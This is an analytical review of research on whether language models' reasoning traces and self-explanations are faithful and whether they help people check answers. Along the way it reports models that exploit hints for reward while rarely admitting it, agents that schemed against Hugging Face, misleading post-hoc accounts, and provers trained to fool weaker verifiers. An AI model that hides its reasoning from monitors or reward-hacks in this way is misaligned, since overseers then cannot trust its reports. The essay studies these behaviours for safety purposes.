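Researchers usually test the traces of large language models by planting hints. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint added, such as a remark that the user favours answer C or code that seems to reveal how the test is marked. If the model switches to the hinted answer, they check whether the trace mentions the hint.

Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) found that reasoning traces mentioned a hint that had influenced the answer in 25% of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 reasoning models that anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions, once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 answers. The share of traces that mentioned an influential hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash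 to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Traces were least likely to mention hints that appealed to consistency with an earlier answer (35.5%), followed by hints about what the user thought (53.9%).

It's hard to tell from these figures whether traces have improved since 2025, because the figures depend on who or what does the classifying. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 hint-influenced answers gave rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

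Either set of figures refutes the belief that a trace is a complete record. Both also weaken the belief that a trace is useful evidence, since a supervisor looking for hints in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces would have missed three out of four. Young cites a more worrying result from the Anthropic study, in which further training led models to exploit hints for reward. A supervisor would most want to catch this behavior, but the models' traces mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

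*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that a trace may leave out a hint without being unfaithful. The hint test assumes that a model's calculation can be written out as a step-by-step story, but any such story will leave out a lot. People's explanations are also incomplete. A woman may give her real reasons for buying a car without mentioning that she liked the salesman.

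That defence is fair for a trace that gives a real but partial reason. It doesn't apply to a trace whose stated reason had no bearing on the answer, and the hint test can't always distinguish the two kinds of trace. Some omissions also matter more than others. A trace that leaves out the user's opinion may still be a decent guide to the answer, but one that leaves out a leaked answer key probably isn't.

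The text that users see may omit even more. By a rough keyword count, Young found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of the answers that followed them. Answers may leave things out simply because they are shorter, so the count doesn't show, as Young concludes, that models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it. Even so, Kambhampati and colleagues point out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't show users the raw traces of their main models, so most people have only the answer and perhaps a summary.

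This also makes it hard for outsiders to repeat the tests on the newest systems, since they can examine only summaries. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, quote Anthropic's admission in its Claude Sonnet 4.5 report that it had no "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". They argue that hint tests will stop working as models stop following hints. Newer Claude models still follow them, though less often when the hint points to a wrong answer.

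### When a task needs its trace

A model can follow the hint "the answer is C" without writing out any steps. If a clue gives the answer only after several steps of arithmetic, the model may need to write those steps down to use it.

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) draws on experiments in which METR gave models clues to questions they could not otherwise answer. According to METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025), when a model needed a trace to use a clue, the trace almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to detect that the model had used the clue. METR suggests thinking of a trace as a scratchpad that helps with memory and planning, rather than as a story about the model's reasoning. Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a similar result. *Claude, GPT, and Gemini All Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) summarises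 it as showing that traces are more faithful when the model needs them to complete the task.

*State over Tokens* (2025) describes a reasoning trace as what lets a process continue from one separate calculation to the next. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) add that a single calculation has a fixed depth, so it can't carry out a search whose length depends on the problem. A model with many dependent steps has to keep its intermediate results somewhere, and it can use the trace. Nwadike and colleagues therefore want researchers to judge models by whether their traces are valid and faithful, which is nearly the opposite of what Kambhampati and colleagues recommend.

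But a model can need a trace without needing what the trace means in English. *State over Tokens* draws this distinction, and the mazes illustrate it. The model trained on the wrong logs would presumably have solved about 10% of the mazes without a log, so it relied on having one, yet the log described a different search. METR's result is reassuring because the monitor could detect the clue from the trace, so the readable content carried information in those tasks. Other tasks would need their own tests, and the results may change as models become able to do more without a trace.

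Traces should therefore be better evidence about long, complicated plans than about single decisions. An agent might need no trace to issue one command that deletes a database, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face spent days on their schemes and would have struggled to do so without writing down intermediate steps. That makes METR's reading of their motives more credible than the hint tests alone would suggest. The messages the agents sent each other are even better evidence because, like tool calls, they had to be usable by the recipient.

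### Asking the model afterwards

Users who want to know why a model did something usually ask it. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic compared one such answer with what they could trace of the calculation. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one part of its network estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit exactly, and together they gave 95. When the model was asked how it got the answer, its response described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the one, and add the tens.

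That explanation describes a correct method, but not the one the researchers found in the network. Their technique captures only part of what happens there, but the parallel paths were clear enough. The model presumably learned to explain addition from text written by people, and separately learned to do addition in whatever way gave the right digits.

People also give explanations of their own behaviour that don't match its causes, as Nisbett and Wilson argued in 1977. But someone who says she carried the one when adding two numbers probably did. Readers who know this about people will give a model's account of how it added the numbers more credit than it deserves.

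Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, tested models' later explanations of their answers on a larger scale by writing the reason themselves. They asked three downloadable models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, and inserted a reason for leaving out an obvious choice at the start of the reasoning trace. Some reasons were extreme and expressed a hatred of humans, while others were plausible, such as that pseudoscientific groups had misused Einstein's name. The researchers then asked the models why the list had left Einstein out. They used 50 lists, with 100 attempts at each per model and condition.

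| Model | Lists still including the obvious choice (extreme / plausible reason) | Later accounts giving the inserted reason (extreme / plausible) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26% / 44% | 5% / 35% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8% / 7% | 18% / 71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8% / 14% | 1% / 14% |

More than 99% of lists included the obvious choice when no reason was inserted. The content of a trace can therefore change a large language model's answer, which is evidence against treating every trace like the shuffled maze logs. But the reasons in the later accounts mostly differed from the inserted one, such as wanting a range of scientific fields.

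The figures for plausible reasons may be too low. Hao and colleagues report 30,000 follow-up questions, one for every altered trace, so they seem to have included cases where the list still had Einstein on it and there was nothing to explain. If so, DeepSeek-R1 gave the plausible reason in up to 63% of the cases where it could have applied, instead of 35%. The same correction would raise the figure for extreme reasons only from 5% to 7%.

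Hao and colleagues also found strong activity in the parts of the models' calculations that they associate with sycophancy and deception. This does not establish that the models were deceiving anyone, and Summerfield and colleagues would want more evidence before concluding that they were. Training that discourages hateful output would also make a model unlikely to repeat "I hate humans" to a user. Whatever caused the omission, someone relying on the model's later account would have received the least accurate explanation when the reason was most alarming.

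Mayne and colleagues defend self-explanations on different grounds. They ask whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case, and measure this with a version of the simulatability gain:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

If observers predict 70 answers out of 100 correctly without explanations and 80 with them, the normalised gain is 10 of the remaining 30, or 33%. The tests covered 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and used 7,000 pairs of cases on topics such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. In most of the data, paired cases differed in at most two details, such as the patient's age. Explanations improved predictions for every model, with normalised gains from 11% to 36.5%.

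A model's explanation might help only because it is sensible, regardless of its source. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model of another family that had given the same answer. The substitutes produced average gains of 28% to 33%, compared with 30% to 36% for the models' own explanations, so they provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit. The remaining advantage of the models' own explanations, between 1.7 and 4.3 percentage points, was small but consistent, and it also appeared in the Gemma 3 models, which generate no separate trace to draw on. Explanations written after the answer therefore seem to contain some information that only the model has, but much less than their confident first-person wording implies.

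The average also conceals some bad failures. Between 6% and 9% of the larger models' explanations left all five observers with the wrong prediction. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and making it swerve into four women. It let the car continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it made the car swerve, so the men died both times. A reader who accepted the stated principle would have predicted the second choice wrongly. The moral dilemmas had the lowest gain of any topic, at 6%, compared with 43% for diabetes.

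*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns that randomness in a model's answers can make an explanation look bad in tests of faithfulness. Mayne and colleagues estimated that an observer who always knew the model's most likely answer would have achieved a gain of 78% for Qwen3-32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B. The actual gains were about 35% for both, so randomness accounts for only part of the shortfall.

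The observers in this study were language models, so people may not gain as much from the explanations. The study also provides little evidence about mechanisms, since the explanation "I carried the one" would help an observer predict most of a model's sums even if the model had added the numbers another way.

### Whether to stop asking for reasons

In *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) go further than Kambhampati and colleagues. They would discourage people from asking models for user-facing reasons and have AI literacy training warn against it. Their concern includes the summaries that Kambhampati and colleagues set aside, and even status labels such as "reflecting" and "planning".

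Lack and colleagues argue that a trace with human-like wording makes the machine look like the kind of thing that could exercise judgment, but that people defer to it only if they also believe it knows more than they do. Everyone accepts that other people can think, for example, but few would let just anyone calculate a drug dose. They therefore call the wording "a vehicle, not a driver", and don't claim that it causes deference. In a study they cite, some clinicians saw an explanation that contradicted known medical facts and concluded that "the model must know something I don't".

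Human-like wording may also lead people to overestimate the range of tasks a system can do. A doctor who reads chest scans well can usually be trusted with other diagnoses, because both draw on the same training and judgment. A program that detects pneumonia may lack this general ability, but people may assume it has it if its output reads like a doctor's reasoning.

Lack and colleagues argue their case without new data. If they are right, changing "thinking" to a duller word would not be enough, because users would still believe the machine knows best. They also doubt that greater faithfulness would solve the problem, since a faithful explanation may still persuade people to accept a wrong answer. In medicine, they would rather have trials. Doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing exactly how they work, because studies have shown that patients benefit.

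A trial can show that a system is right 95% of the time, but not whether it is right about today's patient. An explanation might reveal an error if it names a symptom the patient doesn't have. Discouraging all requests for reasons would lose that chance to catch errors, along with the modest predictive value that Mayne and colleagues found. After the *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling, a lender in the EU also can't refuse to give reasons. But the Court requires an explanation of the procedure actually applied to the customer's data, and a language model's account of itself is poor evidence of that procedure.

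Kambhampati and colleagues want users to decide whether to trust an answer by checking it themselves or with a separate program. They cite an experiment in which traces and summaries made people more likely to accept wrong answers, but the participants could not check the answers themselves.

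## The case for explanations that help people check the answer

Kambhampati and colleagues want explanations to help people check a machine's answer. Supporters of the third view think an explanation can do this without describing how the machine reached its answer, as long as it gives readers something they can check for themselves.

Fok and Weld (2024) argued in *In Search of Verifiability* that explanations help only when people can verify the answer, as Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) summarize it in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*. Suppose a program finds a way through a maze. If it draws a line from the entrance to the exit, anyone can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. A log of the search would reveal more about the program, but it would take far longer to read and wouldn't make anyone more certain that the route works. The line would be just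 as useful if the program had found the route by luck, or if its log described a different maze, as the logs of some of Valmeekam's models did.

Fok and Weld also say in their subtitle that explanations rarely lead to "complementary performance", in which a person and an AI do better together than either does alone. Suppose an AI gets 80 out of 100 questions right. If a person wrongly overrules five of those answers, she must correct more than five of the other 20 for the pair to do better than the AI. She therefore has to be able to tell right answers from wrong ones, and an explanation that makes every answer more convincing doesn't help her do this.

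*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) found that explanations made people agree with an AI's recommendations more often whether or not the AI was right, according to the summary in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026).

### When checking is worth the effort

People often don't check answers even when they could. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) argued that people weigh the effort and benefits of accepting the machine's answer, using the explanation to check it, or doing the task themselves. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) summarises the account as requiring explanations to make checking the advice easier or more worthwhile than trusting it. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that in the five experiments behind the account, with 731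 participants, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking took less effort than solving the task.

A simplified version of the trade-off is that checking pays when

q × d × L > c

Here q is the chance that the answer is wrong, d is the chance that a check would reveal the error, L is the loss from accepting a wrong answer, and c is the effort of checking. Suppose an assistant is wrong 10% of the time, a check catches 80% of its errors, and an error takes an hour to fix. Checking is worth up to 0.1 × 0.8 × 60 minutes, or just under five minutes. If a better model is wrong only 2% of the time, checking is worth less than one minute. People may sensibly stop checking the better model, and they will then miss all of its errors. If an error could destroy a database, a much longer check would still be worth it.

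An explanation can make checking more worthwhile by reducing the effort it takes or by making it more likely to catch an error. If the explanation only makes the answer sound better, the reader will think an error is less likely and will be less inclined to check. Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, found that people who read language models' default explanations overestimated how accurate the models were. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

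Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, found that explanations increased people's reliance on both right and wrong answers, but sources and inconsistencies reduced their reliance on wrong ones. People can check a source, and an inconsistency is a sign that they need to check the answer. But a source helps little if people treat it as a reason *not* to check, as Seymour's Copilot users did when they saw a link and didn't open it.

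### Exam problems too hard for their readers

Palod and colleagues studied how explanations affect readers who can't work out the answer themselves. They recruited people who had finished high school and gave them mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the JEE Advanced, a very difficult entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem.

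Each person saw eight problems with answers from DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong, and judged whether each answer was correct. There were five groups of about 25 people, who saw one of these:

- the answer alone
- the answer with R1's full reasoning trace
- the answer with a summary of the trace
- the answer with an explanation of why it was correct
- the answer with arguments for and against it

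A separate model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the explanations for the last two groups after R1 had answered. It had no access to R1's trace.

Palod and colleagues draw two conclusions that fit their results poorly. The first is that traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative", because they make people accept more answers, right or wrong. The second is that only the arguments for and against helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

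| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points | 43.6% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points | 40.9% |

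People who saw the trace accepted about 15 points more of the right answers than people who saw the answer alone, and almost exactly as many of the wrong ones. On these figures the trace was informative, and it separated right answers from wrong ones as well as the arguments for and against did. Only the one-sided explanation increased acceptance of wrong answers, by about four points. (The paper's recall and accuracy figures imply slightly different rates for wrong answers, of 53% with the answer alone and 55% with the trace, but the difference between them is still small.)

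False trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was highest in the group that got no explanation. Palod and colleagues mention this in a footnote and suggest that these people couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones. That is probably true, but every kind of explanation was still better than none.

The differences are also uncertain. Palod and colleagues compared each group with the one that saw arguments for and against. They found two significant differences in how well people judged the answers:

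- People who saw the answer alone had 28% lower odds of judging an answer correctly (p = .032).
- People who saw the one-sided explanation had 73% higher odds of accepting a wrong answer (p = .017).

Neither p-value would remain significant after correction for the dozen similar comparisons in the paper. In a simpler comparison in the same paper, the difference in accuracy was 7.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.6 to +17.0. The trace group did not differ significantly from the for-and-against group in accuracy (p = .933), in accepting wrong answers (p = .139) or in accepting right ones (p = .072).

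Palod and colleagues did not test the trace against the answer alone, although their main conclusion depends on that comparison. A rough calculation from their figures, treating every judgment as independent, gives p ≈ .03 for the rise in acceptance of right answers and p ≈ .13 for the improvement in telling right answers from wrong. Because each person made eight judgments, the real evidence is somewhat weaker. The experiment doesn't establish that traces inform people, but it also doesn't support the claim that traces make people accept more wrong answers.

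After each problem, participants answered whether the explanation had helped them understand how R1 reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided explanations, even though a different model had written these without seeing R1's work. They said yes for only 56.5% of the traces, the only kind of text R1 had generated while working toward its answer.

When people found a trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers, compared with 35.6% when they didn't. The published figures imply that the answers were right in about 55% of the helpful cases and 44% of the unhelpful ones. So a trace that seemed unhelpful was a slight sign of a wrong answer, but people reacted as if it were a strong one. (People rated the trace after judging the answer, so some may have called a trace unhelpful because they had already rejected the answer.)

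### What a checkable explanation might look like

One problem in the study shows how little the explanations helped people check the answer. It asked for the area under a curve, the integral of x² cos x / (1 + eˣ) from −π/2 to π/2, with four choices. R1 correctly chose π²/4 − 2, or about 0.47. The trace, the summary and the one-sided explanation all worked through the calculus, which most of the people reading them could not have done themselves.

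The arguments against the answer were even less useful for checking. DeepSeek V3 listed mistakes someone might make on that kind of problem, such as a sign error in one step, without finding any that R1 had made. It could have written much the same about a wrong answer. Such warnings might make people more cautious without helping them tell which answers to doubt, and the for-and-against group did accept fewer right answers than the trace group. But they also accepted fewer wrong ones, so unless the difference was luck, the arguments must sometimes have been more specific.

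Plotting the curve is a much easier check. The curve never rises above about 0.55, and the relevant stretch is a little over 3 units wide, so the area must be less than 2. The other three choices are about 4.5, 5.1 and 14.7, so anyone who plots the curve can rule them out without knowing how to integrate. This check has nothing to do with how R1 reached its answer, and none of the four explanations included it.

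The study also gave people little reason to look for such a check. They earned 25 cents for each correct judgment, so someone who judged every answer correctly would have earned, on average, only 12.5 cents more per problem than someone who guessed, which is too little to get most people to work through a page of calculus.

### Finding a faulty step

If a reader can't check an answer directly, she can still check the steps that lead to it. Lim and colleagues studied which format makes the steps easiest to check. They asked GPT-5 to solve arithmetic, logic and factual problems in six formats, and kept only the 27 problems it solved correctly in all six. They then planted one error in some of the solutions. Fifty people, recruited in university classes, looked for errors in all six versions of a problem, then chose the format they liked best.

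| Format | Chose it as favourite | Found the faulty step | Saw an error where there was none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain steps | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| A plan, then the steps | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| A series of smaller questions | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% |
| A general template, then the steps | 14% | 52.2% | 17.4% |
| The most common of five solutions | 0% | 73.2% | 12.5% |
| A direct answer | 6% | 60.0% | 12.5% |

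The format with the plan was the most popular but one of the worst for finding errors. This may be because a plan shows how the work is organised without showing which steps the answer depends on. In another part of the study, more people noticed a change of approach in the solutions with plans or templates than in the plain ones, but they agreed less about which step led most directly to the answer.

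Lim and colleagues also write that people most often saw errors that weren't there in the format they had picked as best for catching mistakes, the series of smaller questions. This is a little unfair to the participants. When asked which format made errors easiest to notice, 16 chose plain steps and only nine chose smaller questions. Smaller questions were the top choice when people were asked which format made it easiest to pinpoint an error, and participants pinpointed errors nearly as well with them as with plain steps.

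The study is too small to rank all six formats. Each person judged each format once, sometimes with an error and sometimes without, so the false-alarm rates for plain steps and smaller questions could differ by as few as three answers. Also, only the smaller questions and the template had errors planted in factual problems. The gap between plain steps and the plan is more convincing because it is nearly 40 points and both formats had errors in the same kinds of problem.

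These were also unusually good conditions for checking. The participants knew they were looking for errors, could compare several versions of the same solution, and had fewer than four steps on average to read. R1's traces can run to pages. Since one bad step can ruin an answer, the reader has to check every step, which takes more work the longer the trace is.

### Errors with nothing to point at

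A reader who checks each step can also fail to notice that one is missing. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 800 people. Each person saw a picture and a short description of a social situation, followed by an AI's reasoning and its verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. Some of the reasoning was sound. In the rest, the researchers had removed an important step, added a contradiction, or added a detail that was not in the picture or the description. People then said whether the reasoning contained "a factual or logical error".

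| Reasoning | Said it contained an error | Agreed with the verdict (1 to 7) | Trusted the AI (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Even when the reasoning was sound, 15.5% of people saw an error in it. Leaving out a step raised that share by only about 24 points, while each of the other two faults raised it by more than 50. People who missed the gap had little reason to doubt the verdict, and average agreement hardly fell. Park and colleagues found that missing steps were the most common fault in unedited reasoning from six AI models. They also found that models given the error-finding task missed the same kind of fault, so a second AI may not catch the missing steps that human readers overlook.

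The wording of the question probably made the gap look larger than it is. Someone who noticed a skipped step in the reasoning might still say that it contained no factual or logical error. Moral verdicts are also harder to check than sums because people can disagree about the right answer, which is partly why Park and colleagues chose them.

Tone also mattered. When the reasoning used words like "clearly" and "definitely", the odds that people reported an error were about 39% lower than with neutral wording. Agreement and trust did not change, so a designer who measured only those would have missed the effect. The estimate covers both sound and faulty reasoning, so some of the drop may come from fewer false alarms.

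The third view relies on readers checking what is in front of them, so they may not notice when an explanation leaves out a step. A designer can reduce this problem by requiring the same items every time. If every report on a code change has a line for tests, a blank line is easy to see, whereas a fluent paragraph that doesn't mention tests looks complete. This works only for omissions the designer has anticipated.

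### Explanations in the same form as the task

An explanation may also be hard to use because it is in the wrong form. *The Persuasion Paradox* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared visual puzzles, in which people complete a 3 × 3 grid of patterns, with reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI was right 60% of the time on both, so anyone who accepted all its answers would have scored 60%. Each group had 20 people.

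| Task | What came with the AI's answer | Accepted right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles | Written explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Visual puzzles | Probability of each choice | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| LSAT questions | Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| LSAT questions | AI's written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| LSAT questions | Expert's written explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
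| LSAT questions | Probability of each choice | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

On the visual puzzles, people who saw only the AI's answer scored 53.5%, so the written explanation improved scores by only 3.5 points. An earlier experiment gave 27 people each piece of help in turn. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer. When they then saw an explanation, either written or a heat map, their confidence rose but their accuracy did not (48.8%).

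On the LSAT questions, AI explanations raised people's scores by 24 points, and people did better with them than the AI did alone. Fok and Weld consider such complementary performance rare. The improvement here came from people accepting more of the AI's right answers and correcting more of its wrong ones.

Cohen and colleagues think the difference comes from the form of the explanation. To use a written explanation of a visual puzzle, the reader has to turn sentences back into shapes and positions while keeping the grid in mind. An LSAT question is already text, so the reader can compare the explanation with it sentence by sentence. This fits Vasconcelos's account well, because the explanations made answers easy to check on the LSAT questions but not on the puzzles. But the experiment did not measure how much effort checking took, and the two tasks differ in other ways. For example, a plausible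 argument may be harder to write for a wrong LSAT answer than for a wrong pattern.

Cohen and colleagues conclude that written explanations "substantially suppress" people's ability to correct the AI's errors on visual puzzles, but the evidence for this is uncertain. They report a significant difference in corrected errors across the kinds of help (p < .001), but on both tasks the test statistic for corrected errors is identical to the one for overall scores, which suggests a copying mistake. The evidence that AI explanations improved LSAT scores is stronger, because direct comparisons with each of the other groups also favoured them (p < .001), though both findings come from groups of 20.

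The paper also describes people's ratings as poor predictors of performance. In these experiments, though, people scored best with the kind of help they rated highest for understanding, clarity and trust, which was probabilities on the visual puzzles and the AI's explanations on the LSAT questions. Ratings can still mislead, since Buçinca's participants preferred the worse design.

### Getting people to look

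Some designers try to make people think before they accept an answer, for example by having a program hide its answer until the user has committed to one of her own. *AI Watchdog* calls such methods cognitive forcing and reports that they have reduced uncritical acceptance more reliably than explanations have, at least in single decisions. But in an experiment where 373 people judged whether psychiatric patients would become violent, three of these methods failed to reduce bias from an AI's advice.

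Forcing people to think doesn't make the thinking easier. If a clinician has no good way to judge whether a patient will be violent, committing to a guess first won't give her one. Phrasing the machine's assessment as a question has helped people judge claims better than a causal explanation did, perhaps because a question directs their attention to something specific.

A program can also save people's effort for the answers most likely to be wrong. Cohen and colleagues calculated the score if a program had accepted the AI's answer whenever its top choice was much more probable than the next, and used the person's answer otherwise. On the visual puzzles, the score would have been 69.5%, higher than that of any of the groups of people. Nobody worked this way in the experiment. The method also depends on the AI's probabilities falling when it is wrong, but on the LSAT questions the AI was usually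 very confident whether it was right or wrong.

### Answers nobody can check

Explanations that help people check an answer work best where checking it is much easier than finding it. Examples are a route through a maze, a quotation with its source and a program with good tests. One objection is that people most need help with answers they can't check, such as a diagnosis from a scan they can't read. For those answers, an explanation can do little except make the answer more or less convincing.

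Palod's experiment partly supports this objection and partly supports a more hopeful reply. Among people who said they could not solve a problem, those who saw only the answer judged it correctly 46.7% of the time, no better than chance. Accuracy was 58.9% with a trace and 56.7% with arguments for and against, so the added text seems to have helped them. But they were still wrong about four times in ten, which is too often for a doctor deciding whether to accept a diagnosis.

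Another reply is to look for a different check, like the estimate of the area under the curve. A machine could suggest one, but the reader would have to trust that the check was good, since a check that every answer passes, right or wrong, is worthless. She might need an expert to design a good check, but she could then use it many times. For some kinds of answer, she can leave the checking to a separate program.

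None of this helps when there is no correct answer to check. A woman whose bank has refused her a loan can't look up whether the refusal was right, and if she never gets the loan, nobody will find out whether she would have repaid it. She can check whether the bank used her correct income and address, but only if the explanation is faithful, meaning that it shows what the program actually used.

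## The case for changing the machine or the vocabulary

When a reasoning trace contains "Wait, let me check that", most readers will think the model is about to check something. Supporters of the fourth view want to make that sentence true by training the model until its text means what people take it to mean. Where no existing word fits what a machine does, they would coin one and teach it to people. Supporters of the other three views disagree about whether people should see sentences like this one, but they would leave the model as it is.

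Either way, a message could be both readable and true. Researchers have tried parts of both proposals, mostly in small experiments.

### Training a model against a weaker checker

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics, rewarding only correct answers, not readability. The model became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each question in several ways, and became largely unintelligible late in training. Contractors had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct, and they became slower and less accurate as the model's training went on.

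The researchers then added a verifier, a much smaller model that scores how likely a solution is to be correct. The larger model, called the prover, writes solutions under one of two instructions. Under the "helpful" instruction it should produce correct solutions that the verifier scores highly, and under the "sneaky" instruction it should produce wrong ones that the verifier scores highly. Each round of training goes like this:

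1. The researchers train the verifier to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, using solutions from earlier rounds.
2. They train the prover against that verifier under both instructions.
3. They add the new solutions to the verifier's training examples and start again from the original models.

For each problem, the prover writes a batch of solutions. If s is the verifier's score for one of them and m is the average for the batch, the reward is:

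s − m, if s is above m and the solution is right when it should be right, or wrong when it should be wrong

−(s − m), if s is above m and the solution is the opposite of what it should be

−1, if s is not above m

A helpful solution that scores 2 points above the average earns 2 if it is right and loses 2 if it is wrong. A correct solution with a below-average score loses 1, so the prover has to write correct solutions that a much weaker model can recognise as correct. The sneaky solutions expose the kinds of mistake the verifier has been missing.

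Over the rounds, the helpful solutions became more accurate, and the contractors judged them faster and more accurately. By the end, people could judge them about as well as they could judge the model's solutions before this training. The method therefore preserved legibility while accuracy rose, a slightly weaker result than the one claimed in the paper's title. The prover also solved fewer problems than the one trained only on correct answers, and Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax.

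The verifier has to be the right size. Training worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. Training became unstable when the verifier had only a ten-thousandth of that power, and when the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but not very legible.

Kirchner and colleagues call a solution legible if a reader can spot any errors in it, a stricter test than being able to follow it. They point out that legibility doesn't depend on how the prover reached its answer. Their training makes the text reliable as a proof, but not necessarily as a record of the prover's reasoning. They suggest avoiding the legibility tax by letting one model solve the problem however works best and training a second to turn the result into a readable proof. That proof would work just as well for checking the answer, but a reader who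 took it for the first model's reasoning would be wrong, like the participants in Palod's experiment who thought DeepSeek V3's explanations had shown them how R1 worked.

### Traces that other models can continue

*Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces REMUL, a method intended to make the trace reliable as a record too. Suppose a model, the speaker, generates a 40-line trace and answers B. REMUL cuts the trace off after 10, 20 and 30 lines, and three other models, the listeners, each complete the reasoning from all three points. The speaker earns a point each time a listener answers B, up to nine, whether or not B is correct. The hypothesis is that a trace is more likely to have produced the speaker's answer if other models can follow it to the same answer.

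A second stage trains the speaker on correct answers. It counts errors only in the final answer, so it does not directly constrain the wording of the trace.

Sivakumaran and colleagues measured faithfulness in several ways. One was the hint test. Another was to insert mistakes into the trace and see how much the final answers suffered, since a model that uses its trace should be led astray by errors in it. These are the averages over four sets of reasoning problems for one speaker, Qwen3-14B:

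| Training | Correct answers | Credited the hint that changed the answer | Damage from inserted mistakes (0 to 1) | Legibility score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3% | 65.9% | 0.70 | 93.2 |
| Correct answers only | 54.0% | 63.6% | 0.68 | 91.1 |
| Listeners only | 48.1% | 69.9% | 0.74 | 94.7 |
| Listeners, then correct answers (REMUL) | 53.0% | 68.4% | 0.73 | 94.1 |
| Mentioning hints | 46.4% | 78.4% | 0.67 | – |

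Training on correct answers alone made the traces slightly less faithful and less legible, as Kirchner's results would suggest. Training with listeners alone made them more faithful and more legible but lowered accuracy by three points. REMUL kept more than half of the gain in hint reporting and improved accuracy. Combining both rewards in a single stage left the model worse than the untrained one on both measures.

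These gains are small. One of the four problem sets had only 120 questions, so its gain of 2.6 points in hint reporting amounts to three answers at most. Even after REMUL, the model failed to credit the hint in nearly a third of the cases where the hint had changed its answer. The legibility scores came from another language model, so they don't show whether people found the traces easier to read.

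The last row of the table shows that a developer who looked only at the hint test would have picked the worst of these models. Training the model directly to mention hints raised the hint figure by more than 12 points, but accuracy fell by about five, and the answers depended slightly less on the trace than before.

The listeners can't distinguish a trace that produced the answer from one that merely leads to it. Claude 3.5 Haiku's inaccurate account of how it added 36 and 59 would have received a full score as a trace, because every listener would have reached 95 from it. Inserting mistakes into a trace is a better test of whether it produced the answer, and it is encouraging that REMUL improved results on that test without rewarding them.

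In *ReFIne*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2025) changed the format of the trace instead. They trained small models to restate the problem, list the facts they would use, give a plan, work through it, and finish with an answer and a confidence score. In their version of the hint test, a note said that "an authoritative professor" had given the answer. When the note turned a wrong answer into a right one, their 4-billion-parameter model mentioned the note 94% of the time on average, compared with 66% for the same model trained on ordinary traces. They attribute the difference partly to the list of facts, which gives the model an obvious place to mention the hint.

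But part of the reward depended only on whether the words "understanding", "facts" and "plan" appeared in the working, and a model can write those words without using the sections they name. Another language model judged the new traces more readable. Lim's participants also liked solutions that began with a plan, but they were worse at finding errors in them than in plain ones.

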